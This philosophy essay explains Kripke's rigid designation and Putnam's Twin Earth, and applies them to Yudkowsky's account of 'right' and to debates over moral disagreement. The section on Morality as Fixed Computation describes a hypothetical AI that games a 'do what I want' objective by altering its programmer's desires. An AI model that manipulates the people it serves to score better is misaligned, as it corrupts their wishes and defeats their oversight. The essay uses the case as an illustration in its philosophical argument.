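# Rigid designation and Yudkowsky's account of the word "right"

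## What is a rigid designator?

A rigid designator is a term that, as we use it, picks out the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. The American philosopher Saul Kripke coined the phrase and made it famous in three lectures at Princeton in January 1970, published as the book *Naming and Necessity* in 1980. His examples were mostly names ("Aristotle", "Nixon") and words for substances ("gold", "water"). Philosophers have since applied the idea to ethics, and some have used it to interpret a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, that "right" names one fixed computation.

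Moral words raise a puzzle that leads to Kripke. Suppose a drug in the water supply or a slow drift of opinion made everyone approve of murder. Most people think murder would still be wrong, even though nobody would mind it. Yet "wrong" is a human word, and it's hard to see what could have attached it to murder rather than to whistling, except something about human minds. If minds determine what "wrong" means, then changing those minds should seemingly change what is wrong.

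This is a problem in metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Moral cognitivism is the view that moral statements can be true or false. Moral relativism is the view that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a person or group. A cognitivist who thinks human minds help settle what "wrong" means, but wants to avoid relativism, has to explain how minds could attach the word to something that doesn't change when the minds do. Kripke showed how minds can do this with other words.

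### Names and descriptions

A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and philosophers use possible worlds to evaluate claims about what might or must be so. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke compares them to the possible results of rolling two dice, rather than to distant planets. Two dice can land in thirty-six ways and actually land in one of them. We can do calculations with all thirty-six without supposing that thirty-five other pairs of dice exist somewhere. We also don't have to work out which die shows six in the state where die A shows six and die B shows five, because we specified the state that way. Likewise, if we ask what would have happened had Nixon lost the election, we have specified that we are talking about Nixon, so we don't have to search the other world for whoever resembles him most.

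David Lewis disagreed. On his theory, "Humphrey might have won" is true because a counterpart of Humphrey, someone very like him, wins in another world. Kripke replied that Humphrey probably wouldn't care whether somebody else, however similar, would have won. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators*, the classical notion of rigidity does commit people to identity across worlds, but they can accept this without believing that the worlds are real.

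Kripke tests whether a term "X" is rigid by asking whether something other than X might have been X. "The US President in 1970" is not rigid, because Nixon was the President then but Humphrey might have been. "Nixon" is rigid, because no one else could have been Nixon. His parents might have given him another name, but he would still have been the same person.

In symbols, write ref(*t*, *w*) for whatever the term *t* picks out when we use it to talk about world *w*, and @ for the actual world. Then *t* is rigid if and only if

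ref(*t*, *w*) = ref(*t*, @) for every world *w* in which ref(*t*, @) exists,

and *t* never picks out anything else in the remaining worlds. Kripke himself mentions the version that logicians use, where each term comes with a function from worlds to referents, and a rigid term is one whose function is constant. Whether "Nixon" still picks out Nixon in a world where he was never born is a question Kripke deliberately left alone, and philosophers differ over whether anything hangs on it.

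A stock example is Benjamin Franklin, who invented bifocals. Compare the actual world with one in which Franklin never bothered and Thomas Jefferson did the inventing:

| Term | Actual world | World where Jefferson invented bifocals |
|---|---|---|
| "Benjamin Franklin" | Franklin | Franklin |
| "the inventor of bifocals" | Franklin | Jefferson |

Kripke (1971), in *Identity and Necessity*, used Franklin to clear up an old confusion about identity. It is contingent (it could have been otherwise) that one man both invented bifocals and became the first Postmaster General, but it is necessary that this man is himself. If *x* and *y* are the same object, then whatever is true of *x* is true of *y*. Since *x* is necessarily identical to *x*, *y* is also necessarily identical to *x*. So a true identity statement between two rigid designators is necessary. This doesn't follow for descriptions,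 because a description can pick out different objects in different possible worlds.

Some critics thought that rigidity was only a matter of grammar, and that a name might be a description we habitually read as standing outside phrases like "it might have been that". Kripke answered with the sentence "Aristotle was fond of dogs", which contains no "might" or "must" for the name to stand outside of. Even so, the sentence would correctly describe only those imaginary histories in which Aristotle himself liked dogs. If some other man had been the last great philosopher of antiquity, whether he liked dogs would be irrelevant. This seems right, and it is why Kripke treats rigidity as a fact about the truth conditions of even the simplest sentences.

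### The metre stick

If a name isn't short for a description, something still has to determine which thing it names. This is called reference-fixing, and whatever fixes the reference needn't be part of what the term means. In Kripke's best-known example, someone stipulates that one metre is to be the length of a certain stick S in Paris at a certain time *t*₀. Kripke asks whether it is then a necessary truth that S was one metre long at *t*₀.

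Kripke argues that "stick S is one metre long at *t*₀" is not a necessary truth, even if a speaker defines "one metre" by the length of S at *t*₀. The speaker used the stick to mark out a particular length, which the stick happened to have. The speaker can therefore say without contradiction that if someone had heated the stick, it would have been longer than a metre at *t*₀. This would be a contradiction if "one metre" meant "the length of S at *t*₀". But "one metre" picks out the same length in every world, while "the length of S at *t*₀" picks out a longer length in worlds where someone heats the stick and a shorter one in worlds where someone chills it.

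"S is one metre long at *t*₀" is contingent, yet the person who set up the system knows it a priori, without measuring anything. Before Kripke, philosophers had generally assumed that anything known a priori must be necessary, because it seemed that without observation we could learn only what must be true. Kripke treated these as separate questions, since whether a statement is a priori depends on how someone can know it, while whether it is necessary depends on how things could have been.

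Kripke himself doubted that the speaker has learned much. He wrote in a footnote that merely fixing a system of measurement doesn't seem to teach anyone a new fact about the world, and he didn't know how to restate the old principle to respect this. But he thought the distinction between fixing a reference and giving a synonym mattered more than the example's status as contingent a priori, and that distinction holds even if the doubt is justified.

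The speaker may not even be able to state what fixes the reference. The only thing many people know about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. If "Gödel" referred to whoever proved incompleteness, these people would have been talking about Schmidt, and it seems plain that they weren't. Kripke suggests that most names get their reference through a chain of speakers going back to an original naming. A later speaker may know very little about that naming, or may have the facts wrong.

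### Water and Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam reached similar conclusions independently, and the story he used to illustrate them is now better known than any of Kripke's. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like ours and where people speak English. The one important difference is the liquid in its lakes and taps, which has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and at ordinary temperatures nobody could tell the two apart.

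The thought experiment is set in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth has the same thoughts and feelings, down to the inner monologue. Yet when they use the word "water", Oscar is talking about H₂O and his double is talking about XYZ. Putnam concludes that a speaker's psychological state doesn't by itself determine what the speaker's words are true of.

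Putnam also wrote out two ways of understanding someone who points at a glass and says "this is water":

1. For every world *w* and every *x* in *w*: *x* is water if and only if *x* is the same liquid as what "this" refers to in *w*.
2. For every world *w* and every *x* in *w*: *x* is water if and only if *x* is the same liquid as what "this" refers to in the actual world.

On the first reading, water is XYZ in any world where the glass holds XYZ. On the second, which Putnam defends, "water" refers in every world to the same stuff as the sample in the actual world, and so it is rigid. If the sample is H₂O, then rivers of XYZ in another world contain no water. Kripke called such stuff "fool's water", after fool's gold. "Water is H₂O" is therefore necessary even though chemists had to discover it, the reverse of the metre stick case. We can imagine evidence that would convince us that water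 isn't H₂O, but given that it is, no possible world contains water that is something else.

The weak point is the claim that "water" already had this strict use in 1750. The word may then have covered anything clear, wet and drinkable, and chemists may have narrowed it later. Putnam considers the same objection in the case of Archimedes and a piece of metal that passed every ancient test for gold. He replies that we could have run further experiments in front of Archimedes. The metal might, for example, have melted at a different temperature from the rest of his gold, and Archimedes would eventually have agreed that it wasn't gold. That is plausible, but it is a guess about what speakers intend, and Putnam admits that nobody can be certain that ancient Greek words worked like modern English ones. The broad lesson, that things outside a speaker's head help to settle what the speaker's words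 mean, has still been popular. This view is called externalism, and the philosopher Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now". Philosophers have also constructed a similar thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, with moral words in place of "water".

### Descriptions that are rigid anyway

Some descriptions are rigid, as names are. "The sum of two and two" picks out the number four in every possible world, because arithmetic is the same in all of them. Kripke, whose own example is "the smallest prime", calls such descriptions rigid *de facto*, meaning that they happen to fit the same object in every world. A name is rigid *de jure*, because its users stipulate that it stands for a single object whichever world they are discussing.

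In mathematics it can be hard to tell which kind of term a symbol is. "π" could be short for "the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter", or it could be a name for the number that this description picks out. Kripke favoured the second answer but admitted that he had only a vague intuition to support it. The argument about the heated stick doesn't help here, because the ratio could not have been different.

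If a moral word names something mathematical, such as a function that takes an action and returns a verdict, the word is rigid. Any description that specifies the function by its inputs and outputs is rigid too. But "the function that human brains compute" isn't rigid, because human brains could have computed a different one.

### Other worlds and other speakers

Kripke's claim about rigidity concerns what a speaker refers to with a word, as that speaker uses it, when talking about other possible worlds. Rigidity does not make it a mistake for other speakers to use the same sound for something else, though people often think it does.

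It is a mistake to worry about how the inhabitants of another possible world talk. English might have developed so that "two plus two equals four" meant something false, such as that seven is an even number. Kripke points out that nobody thinks this makes arithmetic contingent, because we describe that world in our language, not theirs. Similarly, there is a possible world in which everyone uses "wrong" to mean whistling, but that has no bearing on whether murder is wrong there, in our sense of the word.

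A name can be rigid even if speakers in this world use it for different objects. Kripke uses "Aristotle" for only one object, though he knows that the shipping magnate Onassis had the same given name. Someone else may use "Aristotle" for Onassis, or for a pet. Each of these uses can be rigid, and neither speaker is wrong. So although rigidity can explain why murder stays wrong in a world where everyone approves of it, it can't show that two people who argue about what is "wrong" are talking about the same thing.

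### Can "is right" be rigid?

"Right" is usually an adjective, while the definition above suits terms that stand for a single object. In the third lecture of *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke extends his view to natural-kind words such as "tiger" and "gold", and adds that, suitably elaborated, it presumably applies to "hot", "loud" and "red". Elaborating it has proved difficult. If a predicate is rigid when it is true of the same things in every world, then "is a tiger" is not rigid, because there could have been more tigers than there are. If a predicate is rigid when it expresses the same property in every world, then nearly every predicate is rigid, including "is a bachelor", and the definition seems not to mark a useful distinction. Scott Soames raises such difficulties in *Beyond Rigidity* (2002).

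Some contrasts resemble the original one, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "to begin writing" with "to do what the teacher commanded", in a case where the teacher's command was to begin writing. If the teacher had commanded something else, the second phrase would have picked out a different action. One can also avoid the dispute by asking about the noun "rightness", taken as a name for a property.

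Kripke treats "yellowness" this way in a footnote, and the case resembles the puzzle about murder. Human vision fixes the word's reference, which is whatever property of objects causes people, in normal circumstances, to see them as yellow. But "yellow" doesn't mean "tends to look yellow to people", so lemons would still have been yellow if everyone had been blind. Someone who treated "wrong" the same way would use human reactions or wishes to pick out a property, but wouldn't make them part of the property itself, so murder would still have that property in a world of contented murderers. Physicists can investigate the surface of a lemon to find what "yellow" picks out, but it's much less obvious what our reactions to murder pick out.

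## What does Yudkowsky say "right" means, and is it rigid designation?

Yudkowsky answers the puzzle about murder by saying that "right" names a function that takes an act or a situation as input and returns a verdict. The function comes from human brains, but the verdict doesn't depend on what anyone's brain wants at the time. He set this out in a July 2008 blog post, *The Meaning of Right*, and explained it twice more in August after readers had trouble with it.

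### A property that brains compute

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky treats rightness as a property that the brain computes by a more or less stable process, so claims about it can be true or false. That makes him a cognitivist, though he holds that no physical ingredient of an act makes it right. For comparison, suppose someone who knew no arithmetic had a brain that automatically tagged every group of objects with its remainder after division by five. Seventeen pebbles would seem to share some quality with two pebbles. The person might mistake this quality for a physical attribute, like electric charge, but it would still be true that the seventeen pebbles have it and that eighteen don't.

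His account of the process starts with planning. If we should flip a switch to stop a train before it hits a child, then we should pull the string that flips the switch, and we should press the button that pulls the string. The label "should" spreads backwards from an outcome to the acts that lead to it. A simple machine could do this with a single outcome, the child's survival, and its label would mean "leads to the child living". In a human, the label stands for a far larger function that covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. Nobody can write the whole function down, because it is too large and the people who constantly use it don't know what it contains, just as they couldn't list their own neurons.

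The function also includes the moral arguments that would sway the speaker. Yudkowsky needs this to say that people who once approved of slavery were mistaken. If "right" named only a person's current values, a slaveholder who acted on those values would have made no mistake. On Yudkowsky's view, current values approximate the morality that the speaker would hold after hearing all the arguments, insofar as such a morality exists. Even the standard for what counts as an argument is part of the function. A person's values can therefore change a great deal while the function stays the same.

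Yudkowsky also uses the theory to answer G. E. Moore's "open question" argument. Moore pointed out that whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, we can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. Yudkowsky replies that asking "Why is happiness good?" amounts to asking why happiness matches a list that includes happiness, which is like asking why 4 = 4. He says the question feels open because we can't see the list. In 2012 he added that it would still feel open even if someone showed us the complete function, since a written specification wouldn't resemble the feeling it described. This explains why the question would feel open if the theory were true, but it isn't evidence for the theory, because the question would presumably feel just as open if "right" named something else.

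### The murder pill

Yudkowsky's main test case is a pill that makes him want to kill people. The distinction between two kinds of function helps explain what his theory says about this case. "Sexy" can name a two-place function, which takes an admirer and a person admired, so the answer depends on who the admirer is. It can also name a one-place function, which represents one particular admirer's taste and takes only the person admired. Yudkowsky says that "right" is a one-place function like this.

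In symbols, let G(*p*, *s*) be the verdict that person *p*'s own standards give on situation *s*. Take a speaker, Ann, who has swallowed no pill. Her fixed function F is the one we get by filling the first place with Ann as she actually is:

F(*s*) = G(Ann as she actually is, *s*) for every situation *s*.

In one possible world, someone slips Ann the pill and she kills a stranger. Suppose first that "right" means whatever the speaker wants in the world under discussion. We then judge the killing by what Ann wants in that world. She wants to kill there, so the killing is right.

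Suppose instead that "right" names F. The same killing leaves a stranger dead, and F counts heavily against that, so the killing is wrong. We don't need to consult the drugged Ann's standards to work this out.

| What "right" stands for | Killing, in the actual world | Killing, in the pill world |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever Ann wants in that world | Wrong | Right |
| The fixed function F | Wrong | Wrong |

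The drugged Ann may well say "killing is right", but she would be using "right" for a different function. As Kripke pointed out about arithmetic, how people talk in another world doesn't affect what is true there in our sense of the words. Yudkowsky accepts that he might kill people if he took the pill, but says that something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

People's wants can still matter, because they can be part of the situation that F evaluates. One reader asked Yudkowsky how morality differs from personal preference, and another pressed him with the example of ice cream. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in the comments on *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* that if he came to prefer almonds to walnuts, it would be right for him to choose the flavour with almonds. The justification for that choice therefore depends on his state of mind. Killing, however,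 would not become right if he came to prefer it. He distinguishes this dependence for justification from causal dependence, which is always present. For example, a calculator's answer to 2 + 3 depends causally on its transistors, even though the sum isn't about transistors.

### Two calculators, and Ord's summary

The philosopher Toby Ord summarized the July post as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky thought this was wrong, and because Ord was a professional philosopher, Yudkowsky decided he should explain his view again in another post. *Morality as Fixed Computation* begins with an AI whose builder has tried to give it the principle "Do what I want".

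The AI scores one point for each unit of something the programmer weakly wants and two for each unit of something the programmer strongly wants. If the programmer weakly wants X, twenty units of X score 20. But X may be hard to get, and the AI can score 60 by altering the programmer to strongly want Y, perhaps iron atoms, and supplying thirty units of it. Forbidding the AI to modify the programmer doesn't help, because talking to people modifies them too. The underlying problem is that we don't judge a future to be good merely because our brains in that future want what they have. If we did, we would be glad to have an AI make us want something easy to supply.

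Yudkowsky compares this to two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the first computes 2 + 3, and the second computes the answer to "What does this calculator output when someone presses 2, + and 3?" The first can malfunction and give a wrong answer, but the second can't be wrong because whatever it displays is what it outputs. He says people are like the first calculator, but the AI in the story treats them like the second.

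Yudkowsky thinks Ord's summary makes the same mistake. If "I should X" means that I would attempt X when fully informed, then whatever I would attempt becomes right because I would attempt it, and a pill that changed what I would attempt would change what I should do. Full information would not prevent this, since the drugged Ann could know every fact and still want to kill. On Yudkowsky's account, "I should X" means that X is the answer to a long question about how to save people from harm, how everyone can have more fun, and so on.

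Ord could easily have arrived at his reading because Yudkowsky himself had said that "right" covers the arguments that would persuade the speaker. The reading is also easily repaired by changing the summary to "what I, as I actually am, would favour if fully informed". The pill in another world would then make no difference, and the revised summary might well agree with Yudkowsky's account about every case. But it would still make "I should save the child" a claim about the speaker's psychology, whereas Yudkowsky wants it to be about the child.

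### Nothing left over

The next day Yudkowsky tried to put the point more simply. He denied that goodness is some "pure ghostly essence" over and above the particular things we value, such as people being alive, being happy and knowing the truth. The brain checks whether people are alive, happy and free, and attaches the label "good". Because of how brains store labels, this one feels like an additional property that we could move to something else. He thinks that is an illusion, and that we can't take the rightness out of pulling a child off the train tracks and transfer it to some other act.

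People have the illusion that goodness is something over and above all the values partly because every simple definition of goodness fails. Any definition that names one value, or even five, has a counterexample. This shows only that the list of values is long. The argument removes one reason to believe in a separate property of goodness, but it won't persuade someone who believes in it for other reasons, such as thinking it explains why those particular values are on the list.

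Yudkowsky contrasts "should" with "utility function", a term for whatever an optimising process optimises. That notion is independent of human values, since there are possible minds with any utility function, and natural selection has a goal of sorts in genetic fitness. For that reason, people can't use it to decide what to do. Someone who asks which utility function they *should* have is already using the human criterion. In the comments, he described his theory as "real and objective, just not universal". Whether the child got off the tracks doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, though some minds wouldn't care.

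### The dispute over the label

Philosophers have applied the phrase "rigid designation" to these three posts, which do not use it themselves. Richard Chappell did so most clearly, in 2011. Chappell separates what "right" means from why it has that meaning. On his account, "right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things in the world such as happiness and friendship. It has that meaning because the speaker, on some idealisation, desires X, Y and Z. Chappell thinks readers go wrong when they treat the desires as part of the meaning and conclude that morality is about satisfying desires.

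This account has the same structure as Kripke's metre stick example. The speaker's desires determine what "right" refers to, but changing those desires with a pill would not change what is right, just as heating the stick would not change how long a metre is. Chappell offers this as an interpretation of Yudkowsky but rejects the theory itself, mainly because of what it implies about moral disagreement.

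Yudkowsky rejected the label "rigid designation" in *By Which It May Be Judged* (December 2012). He wrote that several philosophers had told him his view resembled rigid designation, but that he didn't see the resemblance. He took the term to mean that a word like "fair" has an intrinsic power to refer to equal division, so that anyone who used it for something else would be making an error. He objected that someone who hears the sound "numbers" and thinks of Euclidean geometry has attached the sound to a different thing and hasn't said anything false. He said that he cared about the thing itself, and he called the word "window dressing".

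Yudkowsky was right about words, but his point is compatible with rigidity. The philosopher Tristan Haze, commenting as tristanhaze, pointed out that "rigid" applies to expressions as people use them in a particular language. Haze thought "is fair" was naturally rigid, because we use it to attribute the same property in every scenario, unlike "possesses my favourite property". Another commenter made the same correction, with an example much like Kripke's two Aristotles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of standard misunderstandings begins with a closely related confusion, about how the inhabitants of other worlds use a term, though it notes that a few philosophers resist Kripke's clarification.

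Yudkowsky replied to Haze that he would like to say "sure" and delete the paragraph, but then someone else would say the essay was just a rigid-designation theory of morality.

Chappell then restated the reading for Yudkowsky, saying that rigid designation was meant to explain how desires could help fix what moral words refer to without being part of what those words are about. "This all does sound good to me," Yudkowsky answered, but he asked whether Chappell could say it without the word "reference", which he didn't consider a basic ingredient of the world. He was uneasy about any story of how moral concepts "came to pick out" certain properties, because it sounded to him like a story of how the successor relation came to pick out the natural numbers. He preferred to ask how our brains came to reflect numbers, or how moral concepts came to have the power to move us.

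"Right" as Yudkowsky describes it fits the label "rigid designator", because a speaker who uses the word his way applies the same function to every possible world, as Kripke's definition requires. Yudkowsky's stated reason for refusing the label was mostly a misunderstanding, and he accepted the substance once Chappell had spelled it out. He also had a better reason, which is that the label classifies a word and he wanted to talk about what the word stands for. Someone can know that "seven" is a rigid designator, for example, without knowing any arithmetic.

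### The pie and the stone tablet

By 2012 Yudkowsky was saying that "right" stands for a logical entity, in the sense that numbers are logical entities. *By Which It May Be Judged* introduces the idea with three people who come across a pie at the same time in unclaimed territory. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. In a case this simple, he says, fairness is the mathematical procedure of dividing into equal parts, and applying it to three people and a pie gives a third each. Xannon's definition is circular, because "what everyone thinks is fair" has no clear meaning until we know what they are thinking about.

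Yudkowsky compares moral judgement to looking at a heap of two apples and a heap of three and noting that their product is six. Nobody would find a six by grinding up the table, but the product is still six, and that depends partly on the apples and partly on arithmetic. Similarly, whether an act was right depends partly on what happened, which is physical and could have been different, and partly on the function, which could not have been different.

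Yudkowsky argues that the function has to be logical by imagining a stone tablet, somewhere in the universe, on which morality is written. If the tablet made things right, recarving it could make it right to slaughter babies, which we can't conceive of. Atheists use the same reasoning, which goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, against the view that God's commands make things right. Yudkowsky extends it to every physical object. No rearrangement of matter would make it right to slaughter babies, so he concludes that what is right must be "a logical thingy rather than a physical thingy".

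The tablet argument shows that what is right can't depend on what happens to be written on some object, but it doesn't show that rightness is logical. If Putnam is correct, no rearrangement of matter could make water anything other than H₂O, yet water is a physical thing. No change we imagine will alter the identity of what a rigid term names, whether that thing is logical or physical. To show that rightness is logical, Yudkowsky also needs his earlier claim that "right" names an abstract computation.

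In *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013), Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, disputed a different step. He agreed with Yudkowsky about the pie, and agreed that no physical change could make it right to slaughter babies. But he objected to Yudkowsky's claims that moral judgement is logic "all the way down" and that it is a logical fact that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. Pigliucci argued that logic needs axioms, and that neither logic nor physics supplies one that ranks life above paperclips. He said such axioms come from biology, in particular from the nature of conscious social animals. In a footnote he complained that the paragraph on rigid designators confused philosophy of language with logic.

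A reader, Ian Pollock, suggested that Pigliucci and Yudkowsky disagreed less than Pigliucci thought, since Yudkowsky could say that biology explains why humans care about this logical entity and not some other one. Pigliucci didn't see how anyone could say that consistently with "all the way down". Chappell's two levels show how, because biology can explain which function our word names, while the function's outputs follow from the function and the facts of the case. Yudkowsky had already written in 2008 that natural selection gave us our morality by accident. Pigliucci is right, though, that logic gives no basis for choosing between functions. A paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that only wants paperclips, also computes a definite function, and that function ranks paperclips above life. When Yudkowsky says that life is *really* better, "better" still refers to our function. He says so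 openly, and thinks "really better" can't mean anything else.

### Does rigidity do any work?

If "right" names a mathematical function, the word is automatically rigid, but that isn't enough to keep murder wrong in the pill world. The two-place function G, which takes a judge and a situation, is just as mathematical and constant. Suppose "right" named G, and we always filled the first place with the speaker as she is in the world under discussion. The word would name the same function in every world, but the pill would still make killing right.

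We could also describe that subjectivist theory by saying that "right" is short for "passes the function that the speaker runs", which picks out different functions in different worlds, as "the inventor of bifocals" picks out different people. On that description the word isn't rigid, but the theory gives all the same verdicts. So whether a subjectivist's "right" counts as rigid depends on how we write the theory down. Yudkowsky's verdict about murder holds because his function doesn't take the judge as an input, not because "right" is rigid.

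Kripke's distinction between fixing a reference and giving a meaning is the part of his work that helps here. It explains how Ann's brain could determine which function she is talking about without also being one of the function's inputs. But the same explanation would work for a creature whose brain picked out a function about paperclips, so it doesn't establish which function "right" names. Yudkowsky can't write the function down either. He can only give some examples of what it covers and point to the human brains that compute it. He expects what those brains compute to overlap a good deal, but he doesn't claim that it is exactly the same.

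## Can people disagree about what is right if each names their own computation?

In August 2008 Chappell raised a problem in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Inseparably Right*. Bob says "Abortion is wrong" and Sally says "No, it isn't," so they seem to disagree. But Chappell argued that on Yudkowsky's theory, Bob's claim is true if and only if Bob's norms prohibit abortion, and Sally's claim depends in the same way on her own norms. If his norms prohibit abortion and hers permit it, both are right and Sally hasn't contradicted Bob. Chappell thought any adequate theory had to allow for moral disagreement, so he concluded that Yudkowsky wasn't analysing morality.

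Neither Yudkowsky's one-place function nor rigidity solves this problem. The one-place function keeps what Ann means by "right" fixed when we imagine her taking a pill, but Bob and Sally are two speakers in the same world, and each may use the word for a different function. Both could still use it rigidly, just as two speakers can use "Aristotle" rigidly for different people.

### Moral Twin Earth

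Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons had already devised an argument like Chappell's in the early 1990s, as an objection to Richard Boyd. Boyd held that moral facts are natural facts and had a theory of how moral words come to refer to them, which Dogramaci (2021) quotes in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*. Roughly, a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. On this theory, "gold" refers to gold because dealing with gold gradually corrects what people say about it, and "good" works in a similar way.

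Chappell sets out the objection in a blog post, *Moral Twin Earth* (2011):

1. Suppose that what causally regulates praise and blame on Earth is whether an act maximises happiness. Then our word "right" refers to maximising happiness.
2. Imagine a planet much like ours where praise and blame depend instead on Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids acting on a principle that one couldn't will everyone to follow. There, "right" refers to conforming to the imperative.
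3. We say that an act is right because it maximises happiness, and the people of Moral Twin Earth say that it isn't right because it breaks the imperative. According to the theory, both sides are speaking truly and talking past each other.
4. But it seems that the two sides are disagreeing about a single moral question.
5. So the theory is wrong about what "right" refers to.

In Putnam's original Twin Earth, by contrast, if Oscar says "water is H₂O" and his double says "water isn't H₂O", we don't feel that they disagree, because they are talking about two liquids. Horgan and Timmons concluded that moral words don't work like "water". They also conjectured that for any naturalist account of how "right" gets its reference, someone could describe a twin planet where, by the same account, the word refers to a different property.

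We can easily construct a Twin Earth case for Yudkowsky's theory by imagining people whose brains compute a different function from ours. Bob and Sally may already be such a case, except that they live on the same planet.

Pekka Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, says that many philosophers think the objection refutes any naturalist realism it applies to. But the objection relies on an intuition that some philosophers don't share. David Merli argued in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) that the example is underdescribed and loses its force once the details are filled in. Dogramaci is sure that he disagrees with his colleagues and his congressman, but much less sure that ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed about whether it was permissible to cut the heart out of a human sacrifice.

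### What ordinary speakers say

The Moral Twin Earth argument depends on what competent speakers would say. Wisdom (2021) remarked in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth* that nobody had tested the argument's core assumption in nearly thirty years of replies.

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011) told participants about two individuals who gave opposite verdicts on the same act, and asked whether at least one must be wrong. In one version, both individuals came from the participants' own culture. In another, one came from a remote warrior society, and in a third, one was an extraterrestrial whose species mainly wanted to increase the number of pentagons in the universe. Participants were most inclined to say that someone must be wrong when both individuals shared their culture, and least inclined when one was the extraterrestrial. The extraterrestrial result is close to Yudkowsky's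 view that humans and paperclip maximizers do not disagree about what is right, because they are computing different things.

Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, separated two questions that the Twin Earth argument treats as one: whether two speakers disagree, and whether at least one of them must be saying something incorrect. They found moral conflicts in which people answer yes to the first question and no to the second. If people ordinarily think of disagreement this way, Bob and Sally could disagree even though both speak truly. For example, they might disagree about what to do, since Bob would vote to ban abortion and Sally would vote to allow it. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, likewise argue that disagreement between communities poses no special problem for one form of naturalism.

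These findings weaken the step from "they disagree" to "they can't both be right", but they don't show that Yudkowsky's theory is correct. Bob presumably wants to stop Sally and also thinks she has made a mistake. It's also unclear how much such answers reveal about the meaning of moral words. Moss et al. (2025) found that people's answers to such questions vary dramatically between moral issues and with social influences. They suggest that people use these answers to signal how tolerant they are of disagreement, so a participant who declines to call an alien wrong may only be trying to appear tolerant.

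### Arguing over approximations

Yudkowsky replied to Chappell the next day, objecting to the supposition that there is no disputing what Bob's norms prohibit. Bob can't read off the output of his own function, any more than we can look at the rules of a small computer and see what it will print. One machine with only six internal states prints more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops. Bob's morality is likewise a compact specification with consequences he hasn't worked out. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of. He may have decided that his Christian upbringing shouldn't influence him, but it may still be determining his conclusion without his noticing.

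Bob can be wrong about abortion by his own standards. Sally can tell him so only if they are talking about the same thing, and Yudkowsky thinks they probably are. In *The Meaning of Right*, he says that two people arguing about what is right are arguing over their approximations to what they would believe if they knew every empirical fact and had a million years to think. In a dialogue he wrote, Bob and Sally each expect that most humans would agree with them after hearing the same facts and arguments. They admit that they might be mistaken, in which case they would both be wrong to think they disagreed.

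This reply doesn't require Bob and Sally to have exactly the same function. Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, so there are four possibilities:

| Verdict of Bob's function | Verdict of Sally's function | Who is mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Sally |
| Not wrong | Not wrong | Bob |
| Wrong | Not wrong | Neither |
| Not wrong | Wrong | Both |

Chappell's objection concerns the case where two speakers disagree about abortion and neither is mistaken about what their own function implies. If the two functions agree about abortion, exactly one speaker is mistaken, even if the functions differ about other things. If both speakers are mistaken, they would swap sides on learning what their own functions imply.

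Yudkowsky accepts Chappell's conclusion in the case of a paperclip maximizer. A paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer do different things but have no common question to disagree about, and the same is true of us and the paperclip maximizer. He thinks it would be extreme to say this about another human. He says even a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if, when fully informed, they would choose to take a pill that cures psychopathy.

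### If humans don't share a function

The reply assumes what Yudkowsky calls the psychological unity of humankind. Larry D'Anna, another commenter on *Inseparably Right*, gave the evolutionary argument that whatever makes us care about morality is a complex adaptation, so it must be much the same in all of us. The reasoning is that an adaptation built by many genes working together can't survive the reshuffling of genes in each generation unless nearly everyone has those genes.

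That is a good reason to expect common machinery, but it doesn't guarantee common verdicts. Nearly all children have the same capacity to learn a language, yet they grow up speaking different ones. If the moral function takes some of its values from upbringing, Bob's and Sally's functions could differ about abortion even after both had heard every argument. Yudkowsky concedes that present-day agreement and disagreement are poor evidence either way, since either may rest on ignorance. This makes the assumption hard to refute, but it also leaves little evidence for it.

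If the assumption fails for some question, then people who argue about it may all be saying something true, and they can settle it only by bargaining, voting or force. Yudkowsky accepts this for extreme cases. He imagines five people who find a pie. One of them, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have all of it, no matter what anyone says. Yudkowsky says the other four should give Dennis a fifth and hold him off by force if he tries to take more. In *By Which It May Be Judged* he adds that when people attach different functions to the word "fair", they want different things but don't disagree about anything.

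The theory would also lose some of its power as a basis for criticising the past. Yudkowsky wants to say that slaveholders were mistaken, but a slaveholder whose function really endorsed slavery would have made no mistake in calling it "right". A commenter raised a related difficulty under *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a post by the blogger Roko. Yudkowsky had said there that an imagined species of baby-eating aliens doesn't have a different view of morality, and that a program that translates the aliens' word as "morality" mistranslates it. The commenter pointed out that a slaveholder could likewise say that abolitionists aren't wrong about morality but are just talking about something else, called "abolitionism".

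Yudkowsky can answer that slaveholders and abolitionists are all human and so probably share a computation, while the aliens don't. This gives a standard for telling disagreement from mistranslation, but nobody can apply it with any confidence because nobody can inspect the computations.

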